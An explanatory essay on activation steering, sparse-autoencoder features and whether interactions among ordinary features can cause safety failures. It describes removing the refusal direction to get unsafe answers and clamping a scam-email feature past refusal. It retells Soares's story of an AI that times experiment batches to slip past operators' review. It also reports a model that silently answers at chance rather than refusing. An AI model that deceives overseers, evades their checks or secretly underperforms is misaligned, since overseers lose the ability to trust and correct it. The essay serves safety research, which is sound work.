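# Is steering safety-relevant features enough, or do interactions among ordinary features cause failures?

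## Features, steering and the question

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, producing a long vector of numbers, called an activation, at every layer and token position. Researchers can read some of what these vectors encode. Many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of activations. One commercial model, for example, has directions for the Golden Gate Bridge, scam emails and flattery. Researchers can also change an activation along such a direction while the model runs, which often shifts its output towards or away from the concept. This is called steering.

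A simple way to use steering for safety is to find the directions that represent deception, dangerous content or refusal, and hold each at a suitable level. This could be enough if every harmful answer depends on some feature that a person would recognise as harmful, since that feature could be held down. But harmful answers may also come from a combination of features that each look innocent, such as a country, a writing style and a chemistry term, in which case the safety team would be holding down the wrong features.

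### Features as directions

An activation $h$ is a vector with $d$ entries, often several thousand. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if features correspond to directions in this $d$-dimensional space. Two features with directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ and strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ then contribute $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$ to $h$. In the classic example from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

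The linearity applies only to the step from features to activation. As Elhage and colleagues point out, a feature's strength is almost certainly a nonlinear function of the text. Later layers can also process the features they receive nonlinearly, and interactions among features come from this later processing.

No definition of "feature" is fully satisfactory. Elhage and colleagues considered several (any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron) and leaned towards the last without committing to it. In steering, a feature is a direction that represents a concept, and its strength varies from input to input. A safety-relevant feature is one that researchers have labelled as bearing on harm or its prevention, and an ordinary feature is one whose label has no evident bearing on safety. These terms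 describe the label rather than the feature's effect, so an ordinary feature can still strongly affect whether a model answers a dangerous request.

Models seem to hold more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in small networks by training one to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Superposition causes interference because the directions overlap,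 so one active feature looks like slight activity in others, and pushing on one can slightly change the others.

### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition makes features hard to find, since no single neuron corresponds to any of them. The standard tool for recovering them is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary:

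$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, called its decoder direction, $z_i \ge 0$ is the feature's strength on the present input, and $b$ is a constant vector. The SAE computes each strength from the activation as $z_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty pushes most strengths to exactly zero, so only a few features account for each activation.

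Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this at scale in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, is in an error term that no feature accounts for. To interpret a feature, the researchers looked at the texts that activate it most strongly, often using another language model to draft the label. They found features for security holes in code, deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and biological weapons. They warned against reading much into the existence of these features, because a model can represent lying without lying itself.

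### Three ways to steer

*From Weights to Activations* (2026) breaks the usual procedure into three steps: choose a concept, compute a vector for its direction, and add that vector to the activations at chosen layers during generation. The vector can be an SAE decoder direction. A simpler method is difference in means, in which researchers average the activations over two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) needed only 32 prompts of each kind to get a usable direction for refusal.

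Adding is one of three operations in common use, which *AbsTopK* (2025) sets out side by side. With $r$ a direction of length one and $\alpha$ a number that sets the strength, adding gives

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

The shift is the same whatever the text. Projecting out removes whatever the activation holds along the direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\, r$$

Clamping fixes an SAE feature at a chosen value $c$. Templeton and colleagues did this by splitting the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, changing one strength in the reconstruction, and putting the error back untouched. The net effect is

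$$h' = h + (c - z_i)\, d_i$$

so the size of the push depends on how active the feature already was. Clamping a silent feature to zero does nothing at all. Projecting out the same direction can still change the activation, since other features may overlap with it. Details of this kind matter when comparing experiments. In their SAE ablations, for instance, Joad and colleagues set the chosen features to zero and passed on the bare reconstruction, which discards the error term along with the features.

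The best-known application is the refusal direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) projected one difference-in-means direction out of chat models at every layer and token position, then posed 100 harmful instructions. Models that had refused nearly all of these now refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while projecting it out gives evidence on whether it is necessary. Most methods assume steering along a single direction, which the same paper treats as the special case $k = 1$ of steering in a space of $k$ directions.

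SAE features can have effects just as dramatic. Templeton and colleagues clamped the scam-email feature to ten times its highest observed value, and the model wrote a scam email that it would otherwise have refused to write. They generally had to go outside a feature's observed range to get interesting results, but values around a hundred times the maximum produced gibberish. They suspect they needed out-of-range values because they were changing one feature at a time, whereas in normal operation several features with related meanings tend to be active together.

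### Interaction

Let $g$ be any single number that measures behaviour, such as the model's harmful compliance rate (the share of harmful requests it answers with usable harmful content, as scored by a judge). The interaction of two features is

$$I = g(\text{both}) - g(\text{first}) - g(\text{second}) + g(\text{neither})$$

where "both" means that both features are present, and so on. This is the joint effect of the pair minus the sum of their separate effects, each measured from the state with neither. If the features simply add up, $I$ is zero.

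An SAE writes an activation as a sum of features, but the effects of those features on behaviour need not add up in the same way. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) prove that the effects add exactly if everything downstream of the activation is affine (a constant plus a weighted sum) over the states they test. The layers of a language model are not affine, so features can reinforce or cancel one another. Ma and colleagues built the SAE Additivity Residual to measure how much they do so.

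One artificial neuron is enough to show the worry. Take

$$g = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$$

and suppose that $g$ measures harmful output, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two ordinary features that are each either absent (0) or present (1).

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Either feature alone gives 0 and the two together give 0.5, so the interaction is 0.5, which is the whole effect. Suppose there is also a third feature, $x_3$, which is labelled "harm" but does not appear in the formula. If a safety team sets $x_3$ to zero, the harmful output stays at 0.5.

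In this example, steering a single feature is enough to stop the harm, since setting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ to zero works. The difficulty is picking the right feature. A team that starts from harmless text and switches features on one at a time will miss both, because neither has an effect on its own. The team will find both if it instead starts from a failing case and removes features one at a time, since the harm vanishes when either is removed. A separate problem is that an ordinary feature presumably has ordinary uses, which suppressing it everywhere would damage.

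The size of an interaction also depends on what $g$ measures. Suppose two features each add 2 to the log-odds of a harmful answer, which start at −4. Their effects add on the log-odds scale, so $I = 0$. For the same model, the probability of a harmful answer is about 2% with neither feature, 12% with either one, and 50% with both, which gives an interaction of 0.28. Anyone reporting a large interaction therefore needs to state the scale. A threshold anywhere between the features and the final yes or no will also tend to produce a large interaction.

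Features can interact drastically in real models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes three features in small open models that can substitute for one another. Suppressing any one of them left the model's performance on unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced its output on those tasks to placeholder text. The three feature directions were nearly at right angles, so overlap is an unlikely explanation. However, the experimenters produced this interaction by steering, whereas a natural interaction occurs among features that the model activates on its own.

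### Three claims that get merged

People who argue about whether steering is enough tend to slide between three claims:

- (a) Steering the labelled features prevents the failures that matter.
- (b) Natural interactions among ordinary features cause failures while the labelled features stay quiet.
- (c) Steering one feature disturbs others and so causes new failures.

Templeton and colleagues gave an ambitious version of (a) as an example of what future work might establish, namely that suppressing certain features gives "high assurance" that the model will not help with weapons of mass destruction. They did not claim to have shown this, and said that nothing in their work demonstrated that any feature was useful for safety in practice. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides more modest support. Steering with a feature selected for refusal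 gave the highest refusal rates on unsafe prompts, across all the datasets and both models. But a higher average refusal rate does not provide high assurance, which has to cover the prompts that nobody thought to test.

That experiment also supports (c). In its control condition, which used a random feature for steering, refusal fell close to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. This is a bad steering side effect, meaning a change in behaviour other than the one intended. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) treats such effects as normal, describing steering a feature as "rarely clean".

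Results like these show that ordinary features can affect refusal, but they aren't evidence for (b). Steering often forces a feature to a strength it never reaches in normal use, and the resulting activation may be one that no prompt would produce. Side effects can also occur without any interaction, because steering along a direction that overlaps with the refusal direction weakens refusal by plain addition. To establish (b), researchers would have to show that a combination of ordinary features arises on real prompts at natural strengths, that the labelled features are inactive when it does, and that breaking up the combination removes the failure.

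Claims (a) and (b) can also both be false for simpler reasons. The relevant feature may be missing from the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet contains. The label may also be wrong about what a feature causes, even if it correctly describes when the feature fires. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered features that had been labelled as AI self-disclaimers based on the texts that activate them, and found that this produced a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another.

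Even a correctly labelled feature that detects its concept well may steer the model badly. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search an SAE dictionary for the feature that best matched a given concept. The best agent score for separating texts about the concept from other texts was 92.91 out of 100, against 98.92 for features chosen by experts. For pushing the model's output towards the concept, the best agent score was 31.47, and the experts' features scored only 57.75.

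A behaviour can also have more parts than its label suggests, so a single direction may control only some of them. When Joad and colleagues projected out the refusal direction they had derived from safety prompts, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

The evidence that comes closest to (b) without establishing it is that ordinary features can affect safety. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) selected features by their influence in a task that steers models towards safe answers to jailbreak prompts. Of the ten most influential, four responded to text with safety-relevant content. The other six did not, and seemed to adjust the surrounding conversation. Steering only the features labelled as safety-relevant would have missed those six. But the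 effects of all ten might simply add together, in which case the remedy would be to steer more features, and interactions would play no part.

Even if (b) is true, it counts against (a) only to the extent that the failures matter. Interactions among ordinary features might cause many odd answers but no dangerous ones. They might also activate a labelled feature at a later layer, where steering could still counteract them. So "quiet" in (b) has to mean quiet at every layer where someone is steering.

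### One pass and many steps

Everything so far concerns a single pass through the network, the computation that yields one token. Ma and colleagues, for example, alter features at one layer and one token position and measure what follows. Harm can also build up across many passes. An agent might compile a list of a company's staff, then write a friendly note in the style of its finance director, then register a web address one letter away from the company's own. Each step has innocent uses, but together they make a phishing attack. Because the steps combine in the transcript or in the world, no single pass need contain an interaction in the sense of the formula above.

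The boundary is a little blurred because each pass reads the earlier text. By the third step, the staff list and the note are both in the agent's context, and features from earlier tokens can combine with features from the current token within a single pass. A feature for phishing might then become active, and steering could act on it. The feature might also stay inactive, particularly if the steps are spread over separate sessions that share no text.

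The two kinds of combination call for different evidence and different defences. Finding that interactions within each pass are small would not show that a long task is safe, and an agent doing harm through a series of individually harmless actions would not prove (b). A developer can look for the features responsible for an interaction inside one pass and steer them. When each step of a plan is harmless by itself, there may be no single activation to correct, so the developer has to watch the whole sequence of actions.

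## The arguments from theory

Testing a model covers only the prompts that someone tried, and the possible prompts are practically endless. Working feature by feature might escape this limit, because a model presumably has a finite number of features. Elhage and colleagues proposed examining a model's parts to gain confidence that it will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. With a complete list of features, researchers could make claims about all of them at once, which they called "a significant step" towards showing that certain circuits don't exist in the model. (A circuit is a group of features, connected by the model's weights, that together carry out a computation.) A complete list would also help with dangers that nobody had thought to test for, because it would include features that nobody had looked for.

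Superposition makes it hard to list all of a model's features, because researchers who recover them after training can't easily tell how many there are. The list also has to hold for every kind of input, including kinds absent from the training data. Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks often represented features that occur together at right angles to one another. A researcher who studied one narrow type of text could therefore see little overlap among its features and miss their overlap with features that appear in other text.

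### From a list of features to a safe model

Suppose that researchers overcome all this and have the full list. Elhage and colleagues did not claim that steering would then make the model safe, and getting there takes a further assumption. Let $H$ be the set of features whose labels bear on some harmful behaviour. The argument would run:

1. The list contains every feature in the model, so $H$ leaves out none that a person would label as harmful.
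2. If every feature in $H$ is at zero, the model does not produce the harmful behaviour.
3. Steering can hold every feature in $H$ at zero.
4. So the steered model does not produce the harmful behaviour on any prompt.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2. A complete list does not guarantee that premise, as the artificial neuron described earlier shows. The premise is easy to miss because it seems natural that a harmful act needs a harmful ingredient.

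A weaker premise could be enough for monitoring, namely that at least one feature in $H$ is active whenever the harmful behaviour occurs. A developer could then set an alarm to trigger when any of those features activates. But a feature can be active during deception without contributing to it, and holding such a feature at zero would keep it from triggering the alarm without stopping the deception.

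If premise 2 were true, it would save a vast amount of work. Checking each feature in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained would take about 34 million checks, while checking every pair would take about 560 trillion. There are around $10^{1643}$ possible sets of 300 features, and 300 is roughly the upper limit on the average number active per token. Almost none of these sets will ever occur on any text, but nobody can say in advance which of the rest are dangerous.

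Elhage and colleagues' answer to this kind of explosion was decomposability, the property that each feature's meaning does not depend on the values of the other features. This lets researchers understand a model one feature at a time, but the features' effects can still depend on one another. For example, a feature for France can mean France in every context and still push the output towards "Paris" only when a feature for capital cities is also active. Premise 2 is about effects, so even perfect feature labels would not settle it.

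Templeton and colleagues wrote that a truly satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits that safety-relevant features belong to. They also said they lacked rigorous methods for telling whether their features faithfully capture what the model computes. Both points bear on premise 2, which concerns what happens downstream when a feature is removed.

### Harmless thoughts that combine into deception

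In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued against a claim close to premise 2. He was responding to researchers at large AI companies who had suggested to him that simply training an AI not to be deceptive had a decent chance of working. He set aside the familiar worries that developers might be unable to recognise the beginnings of deception inside the AI, and that penalising the deceptive thoughts they can see might teach it to have ones they can't. He imagined an AI whose internal mechanisms recognise the beginnings of a deceptive thought and shut it down, which is very close to steering a deception feature to zero.

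Soares thinks that the AI may deceive its operators anyway. His reasoning has four premises:

1. Whether deceiving the operators would advance the AI's goals is a fact about the world. Removing deceptive thoughts from the AI does not change that fact.
2. A capable AI has many general patterns of thinking, such as simplifying a problem or looking at it from another angle. Each is useful, and none is deceptive.
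3. As the AI gets better at combining these patterns, some combinations will find and exploit the advantage that deception offers, without passing through any thought that the detectors recognise.
4. Training an AI to avoid direct thoughts of deception costs it little, but training it to avoid combining useful patterns in new ways would cripple it.

He illustrates this with a story about an AI that sends experiments to a biology lab run by humans. The operators inspect unusually long batches of instructions and often discard them, which holds up the lab. The AI has no memory of the discarded batches. It knows only that delays rise steeply with batch length, and it extrapolates a more than 1% chance that its latest batch will lock up the lab for 200 years. Its training has made it very cautious about accidents on that scale. The direct approach would be to work out what triggers the operators'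 review, but the detectors blank out any such thought.

A monitoring process inside the AI registers only that work on an important problem keeps stalling. It applies a technique that has helped with other problems, which is to translate the problem into an abstract form, in this case a graph, and solve it there. The nodes represent the operators, and the weights represent how carefully each of them tends to check the AI's output. A brute-force search of the graph returns a plan to send the long batch on a particular weekday, after a dozen or so much smaller requests, and this gives the AI a way around human oversight. The detectors did not fire because they had never had to work on graphs, and detectors that did react to such graphs might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

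Soares calls the story fanciful and does not expect real AIs to think like this. He claims that any set of thinking tools strong enough for hard engineering will have some gap, even if it isn't this one.

He offers two solutions. Developers could build an AI whose goals deception would not actually serve. Such an AI could consider "with all its might" whether to deceive its operators and correctly conclude that it shouldn't. Or developers could ensure that the AI never combines its thinking patterns in a way that leads to deception. He accepts that this is possible in principle, but says that developers would need a deep understanding of which patterns the AI has and how it combines them. They would probably want to approve in advance the subjects it may reason about, and have it raise a flag whenever a clever new combination makes its predicted chance of success jump, and they would need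 a large staff to review the flags.

### How well the premises hold up

Whether deception helps an AI depends on its goals. If an AI wanted to be honest as much as it wanted good experimental results, it would apply the same intelligence to both, and would look for ways its own plans might mislead someone. Similarly, a manager at a company whose managers sincerely hold to certain rules might suggest running a computer search over possible courses of action and hiring contractors to carry out the results, so that nobody at the company breaks a rule personally. A colleague who cared about the rules would object that this is just a way of getting round them. An agent can also hold two aims stably. If it maximises $\log A + \log B$, where $A$ is engineering success and $B$ is honesty, it will put effort into both, because the total plunges if either gets close to zero.

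This amounts to Soares's suggestion of making the fact false, and pessimists doubt that anyone knows how to do that. Penalising deceptive thoughts may produce something closer to a reflex against those thoughts than an aim to be honest. It also penalises getting caught rather than deceiving. Honesty may be a harder target than an engineering goal, because it rules out a broad category of behaviour with unclear boundaries.

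Whether honest goals are easy to instil hardly matters for steering. Holding a deception feature at zero blocks one kind of thought, but it gives the AI no reason to avoid other thoughts that lead to the same result. If honest goals do turn out to be easy to instil, that will be a result of training, not of steering.

The story also depends on the detectors failing once the AI has turned the problem into a graph, and there is some reason to doubt that they would. Templeton and colleagues found features that respond to the same concept in several languages, and in images even though the SAEs had trained only on text. Their feature for insecure code also activated on pictures of people bypassing security measures. A feature for evading oversight might likewise still activate when the problem is expressed as a graph. The AI also has to turn the solution back into a message to the lab, when it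 is dealing with operators and delays again.

An AI could restate a problem as a graph of numbered nodes, which can remove nearly everything that makes the problem recognisable, and pass the graph to an ordinary search program that has no features. Soares mentions an extreme case in which the AI decides it isn't smart enough for a task and writes another AI to do it. Failing to copy the deception detectors into the new system is not in itself deceptive, so nothing would stop the AI from leaving them out.

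Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center read a draft and asked why the nearest way round the detectors would be a graph search "instead of something far more mundane". Soares thought this was a good question but did not settle it. The answer matters in practice because developers could hope to find a mundane workaround, such as a euphemism, by testing present models, whereas one that requires inventing a new method of reasoning might not appear until a much more capable model arrived.

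Banning all new combinations of ideas would surely cripple the AI, but developers only need to stop the combinations that lead to deception. They could try to do so by checking finished plans. A checker might restate each plan in several ways and test whether it would mislead anyone. In the lab story, the plan looks innocent unless the checker can reconstruct why the batch must go out on that particular weekday, so the checker has to improve as fast as the planner does. Even if this works, it relies on a second layer of reasoning, which a fixed steering vector can't supply.

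### Combinations that recur

A more serious objection to the claim that harmful combinations will escape notice is that a combination that occurs often enough should acquire its own feature. Training favours forming one when recognising the combination directly improves the network's predictions often enough. For example, when Templeton and colleagues examined the word "Bridge" in "Golden Gate Bridge", they found activity in a feature for the word "bridge" in many languages, another for phrases containing "Golden Gate", and a third for that particular bridge. Researchers have since traced a dangerous combination that has its own feature.

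If models usually work this way, researchers can soon find the feature for a harmful combination, label it and add it to $H$, which makes premise 2 true again for that behaviour. The worry about interactions is then only a worry that $H$ is incomplete.

Soares's reply is that a new combination has no such history. In his story, the technique of translating a problem and solving it elsewhere develops in many small steps, on many different problems, none of which involves deception. The technique is already complete when the AI first uses it to deceive. So there was no earlier, weaker version of the deception for developers to penalise or for training to build a feature from.

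The reply applies to more than brand-new ideas. Only training changes a model's weights, so a combination can occur a million times a day in deployment without getting its own feature, unless developers train on those conversations. A feature may also exist in the model but be missing from the researchers' dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger the dictionary they needed to get a feature for it. They classed about 65% of the features in their largest dictionary as dead because these did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens. A working feature for a concept that appears less than once in 10 million tokens would look much the same.

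So the objection is strong for failures that recur and do limited damage each time, such as writing scam emails, because developers can collect cases, look for a common feature and suppress it. It is much weaker for a failure that is disastrous the first time it happens.

Soares's argument is also limited as evidence about features. The patterns in his story are steps in a long course of reasoning, in which one process starts another and passes on its results. The story never depends on two ordinary features being active together in one forward pass and having an effect that neither has alone. Something similar might happen within a pass, but only over a fixed number of layers, and Soares gives no example. *Deep Deceptiveness* therefore argues that many harmless steps can add up to harm, which only indirectly supports the claim that interactions among ordinary features cause failures.

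Soares's argument is also hard to test. He warns that making today's AIs honest would not be much evidence against it, since he expects trouble only once AIs become good at recombining ideas. His position is consistent, but it means that experiments on present models could more easily support his argument than undermine it.

### Whether deception has a feature

Soares assumes that the developers in his scenario have working detectors for direct deception, which may be generous. "The model is deceiving the user" describes what a system believes and is trying to do, while "this feature is active at layer 20" describes how it computes. Steering a deception feature requires the two descriptions to correspond, so that one internal quantity is high when the model is deceiving and low when it isn't.

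A capacity such as deception might not have a single feature of its own. A chess program that searches through thousands of continuations can be said to know that one move is better than another, but that knowledge comes from the search as a whole, not from any single item in its memory. A model might also represent the same fact in several overlapping ways, so that suppressing one leaves the others working. Or deception might consist of simpler capacities. To deceive someone strategically, a model needs some picture of the world and of its own situation, an estimate of what the other person believes, a goal that lasts long enough to plan for, and usually some way to hide its reasoning. Most of these have honest uses. A tutor, for example, needs to estimate what a pupil believes. If deception is a particular arrangement of such capacities, all of its parts could be on the list of features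 without any of them belonging in $H$.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that researchers who study the causal mechanisms inside networks need philosophy to clarify their concepts. The concept of deception could use such clarification. The refusal direction shows that a concept can neatly match a direction inside a network, but it is weak evidence that deception has a similar match. Refusing is a single act that anyone can see in the output, whereas deception is a relation between what a model represents, what it tells someone and what that person will come to believe.

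A detector may not need a deception feature. It could compare what the model represents as true with what the model outputs, and flag any difference. There is some evidence that models evaluate the truth of a statement separately from whatever determines whether they will lie about it. Such a detector would be useful even if it caught only some kinds of deception, and researchers could build it without first working out how every mental description relates to every mechanism.

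The method should work best on simple facts, such as which country Paris is in. It is less clear that a model has a readable representation of whether a safeguard is adequate or whether a program has security flaws. A model might also tell users what they want to hear without representing it as either true or false. Some deception also involves no false statements. The AI in the lab story sends accurate instructions on a well-chosen day, so a detector that looks for lies would miss the deception.

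In a simple test, Templeton and colleagues told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which its architecture does not allow, and the model claimed to have done so. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they clamped this feature to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget things. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. One feature was enough to correct the false claim, which counts in favour of steering. But nobody would have known from the label "internal conflicts and dilemmas" to use that feature here, and the researchers found it by examining a failure they had already seen.

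Xu thought that people who hope for non-deceptive AI mostly want to train it to report its internal states faithfully. Soares expected the same trouble with this approach. An AI might understand its internal states well but not care about reporting them, and shallow training in honest reporting might not keep up as the AI becomes more capable.

### The complex-systems critique

Some critics think explaining models through their parts is a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare language models to weather systems and brains. In such systems, huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections, producing properties that no small group of components has. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend that AI researchers begin with large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast rain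 without tracking molecules.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave things out. A large model's weights can fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fit in a kilobyte. If so short an explanation captured everything the model does, the model itself could presumably have been far smaller. The explanation will omit the edge cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and Hendrycks and Hiscott say risks often arise in those cases. They also point to interpretability research's poor track record. Researchers spent months looking for the neurons behind a single task in DeepMind's Chinchilla model, but the set they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving SAEs lower priority, after SAEs did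 worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

*The limited upside of interpretability* reaches a similar conclusion from computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if no shortcut can predict what it will do faster than running it. If an advanced AI's interactions with its environment are irreducible, studying its internals in fine detail is unlikely to yield a reliable safety plan. The author sees more hope in coarse-grained models of the AI's behaviour.

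These arguments support the worry about interactions less than they seem to. Someone who checked features one at a time would miss a property that emerges from many components. But mechanistic researchers mostly work with features and circuits, which are already a level above individual neurons, so the comparison with molecules is unfair. Biologists have also found mechanisms in many complex systems, including the heart, whose billions of cells work together as a pump.

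The compression argument also has a gap. Safety requires true statements about a few behaviours, and a short statement can be true of a very complicated system, even though no paragraph could predict everything a large model will output. The irreducibility argument has the same gap, because parts of an irreducible system's behaviour can still be predictable. The Game of Life, for example, is a simple program whose patterns of cells can be impossible to predict without running it, yet a small shape called a glider moves across its grid in a regular way.

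Despite their doubts about mechanisms, Hendrycks and Hiscott favour steering as part of a broader approach called representation engineering. They report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack, and to remove knowledge with dangerous uses. They don't think safety has to wait for an explanation of how this works. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* argues similarly, noting that doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without an explanation of how they work.

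This position is hard to reconcile with the argument about edge cases. A steering direction with 4,096 entries, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 8 kilobytes, so it drastically compresses whatever the model does when it is being honest. If short explanations leave out rare cases, such a direction may well leave them out too. Defenders of the position can answer that a direction is a means of control, which has to work but need not explain anything. But then the only way to know whether it works in rare cases is to test them, and listing features was originally attractive because it might cover cases nobody had tested.

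## How features combine inside a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, keeps a running activation for each token. Each layer computes an update from this activation and adds it back, so contributions from different layers combine linearly. Features can interact through any of three nonlinear operations used to compute the updates: the feed-forward part of each layer applies thresholds, the attention part multiplies features together, and normalisation divides the activation by its overall size.

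### Thresholds

The feed-forward part works on one token position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the activation and outputs little or nothing unless the sum is high enough. Two features can together make the sum high enough when neither would alone, as in the artificial neuron described earlier.

Thresholds can also hide a feature's effect. Suppose a neuron fires by default and either of two features can silence it:

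$$g = \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

The output is 1 when neither feature is present and 0 when either or both are, so the interaction is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. A researcher who starts with both features present and removes only one of them will see no change, whichever one it is, and may conclude that neither matters. In the earlier example, removing features one at a time was the method that worked.

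In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a tool that makes such thresholds visible. Their cross-layer transcoder resembles an SAE, but it imitates what the feed-forward layers compute instead of reconstructing an activation. Each of its features adds up its inputs, outputs zero if the total is below a threshold, and outputs the total otherwise. When they traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model, they found features that work like entries in a lookup table. One responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it feeds into features for sums ending in 5, a last digit that neither number determines by itself.

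Suppression also occurs in real models, and it can cause failures. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the same tool to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions it can't answer. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default in any conversation with a user, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because his name is familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Inhibiting the "known answer" features strongly enough made the model decline.

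Features with no evident connection to harm caused a mild failure in an unsteered model, and steering a small group of them fixed it. It is unclear whether these features interacted, because the trace is also consistent with each one subtracting its own share independently.

### Attention multiplies features

Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions. For the current token, a head scores every token so far, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and copies information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The current token is on the "query" side, and the tokens it might draw on are on the "key" side.

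Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, wrote the scores in terms of features. In the standard design, the score is

$$s = h_q^\top W h_k$$

where $h_q$ and $h_k$ are the activations at the query and key positions and $W$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. If the query activation is a sum of features with strengths $x_i$, and the key activation is a sum of features with strengths $y_j$, then multiplying out gives

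$$s = \sum_i \sum_j x_i\, y_j \,(d_i^\top W d_j)$$

plus some terms for the constant vector and the reconstruction error. Each term contains one feature from each side, and it vanishes if either is absent. Applying the interaction formula to the score, with feature $i$ on the query side and feature $j$ on the key side, gives exactly $x_i y_j (d_i^\top W d_j)$. Interaction between features is therefore the ordinary way in which a head selects a token.

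Converting scores into weights adds a further nonlinearity. If two tokens have equal scores, each gets 50% of the head's attention. If one token's score is higher by 2, it gets 88%, and if it is higher by 4, it gets 98%. So if two pairs of features each raise that token's score by 2, the first pair adds 38 percentage points to its share of attention and the second adds only 10.

Kamath and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. They found that the answer depends on how colour and fruit features pair in two sets of attention heads, which respond to whether the stated colour fits the fruit. When "yellow" features on the query side pair with "banana" features on the key side, scores rise in the first set, which leads to "Yes", and fall in the second, which leads to "No". Pairing "red" with "banana" does the reverse. Raising one "red" feature and lowering one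 "yellow" feature in the query input to these heads was enough to flip the answer from "Yes" to "No". The features on the "banana" token differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this.

The same heads seem to check simple sums, so they may test for consistency more generally. Fruit and arithmetic are harmless topics, but the example shows two ordinary features jointly determining an answer in normal operation.

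Heads can also compensate for one another. In another test, Kamath and colleagues had to remove certain features from the key side of roughly 3 to 10% of all heads to stop the model from repeating a name. When they held the attention patterns of the remaining heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head starts attending to it. If a developer blocks one route to a behaviour, another may therefore take over.

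### A natural interaction that involves harm

The November 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* gives the clearest traced case of a harm-related interaction in an unsteered model. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test. When researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, the model did not openly refuse, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

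A feature for correct answers was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, so the information was usually present. But the heads that normally select the right option no longer reliably attended to it. Harm-detection features on the key side combined with a "refuse and redirect" feature on the query side to lower the attention scores. In a typical head of this kind, the effect of this pairing was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean for 1,000 random feature pairs.

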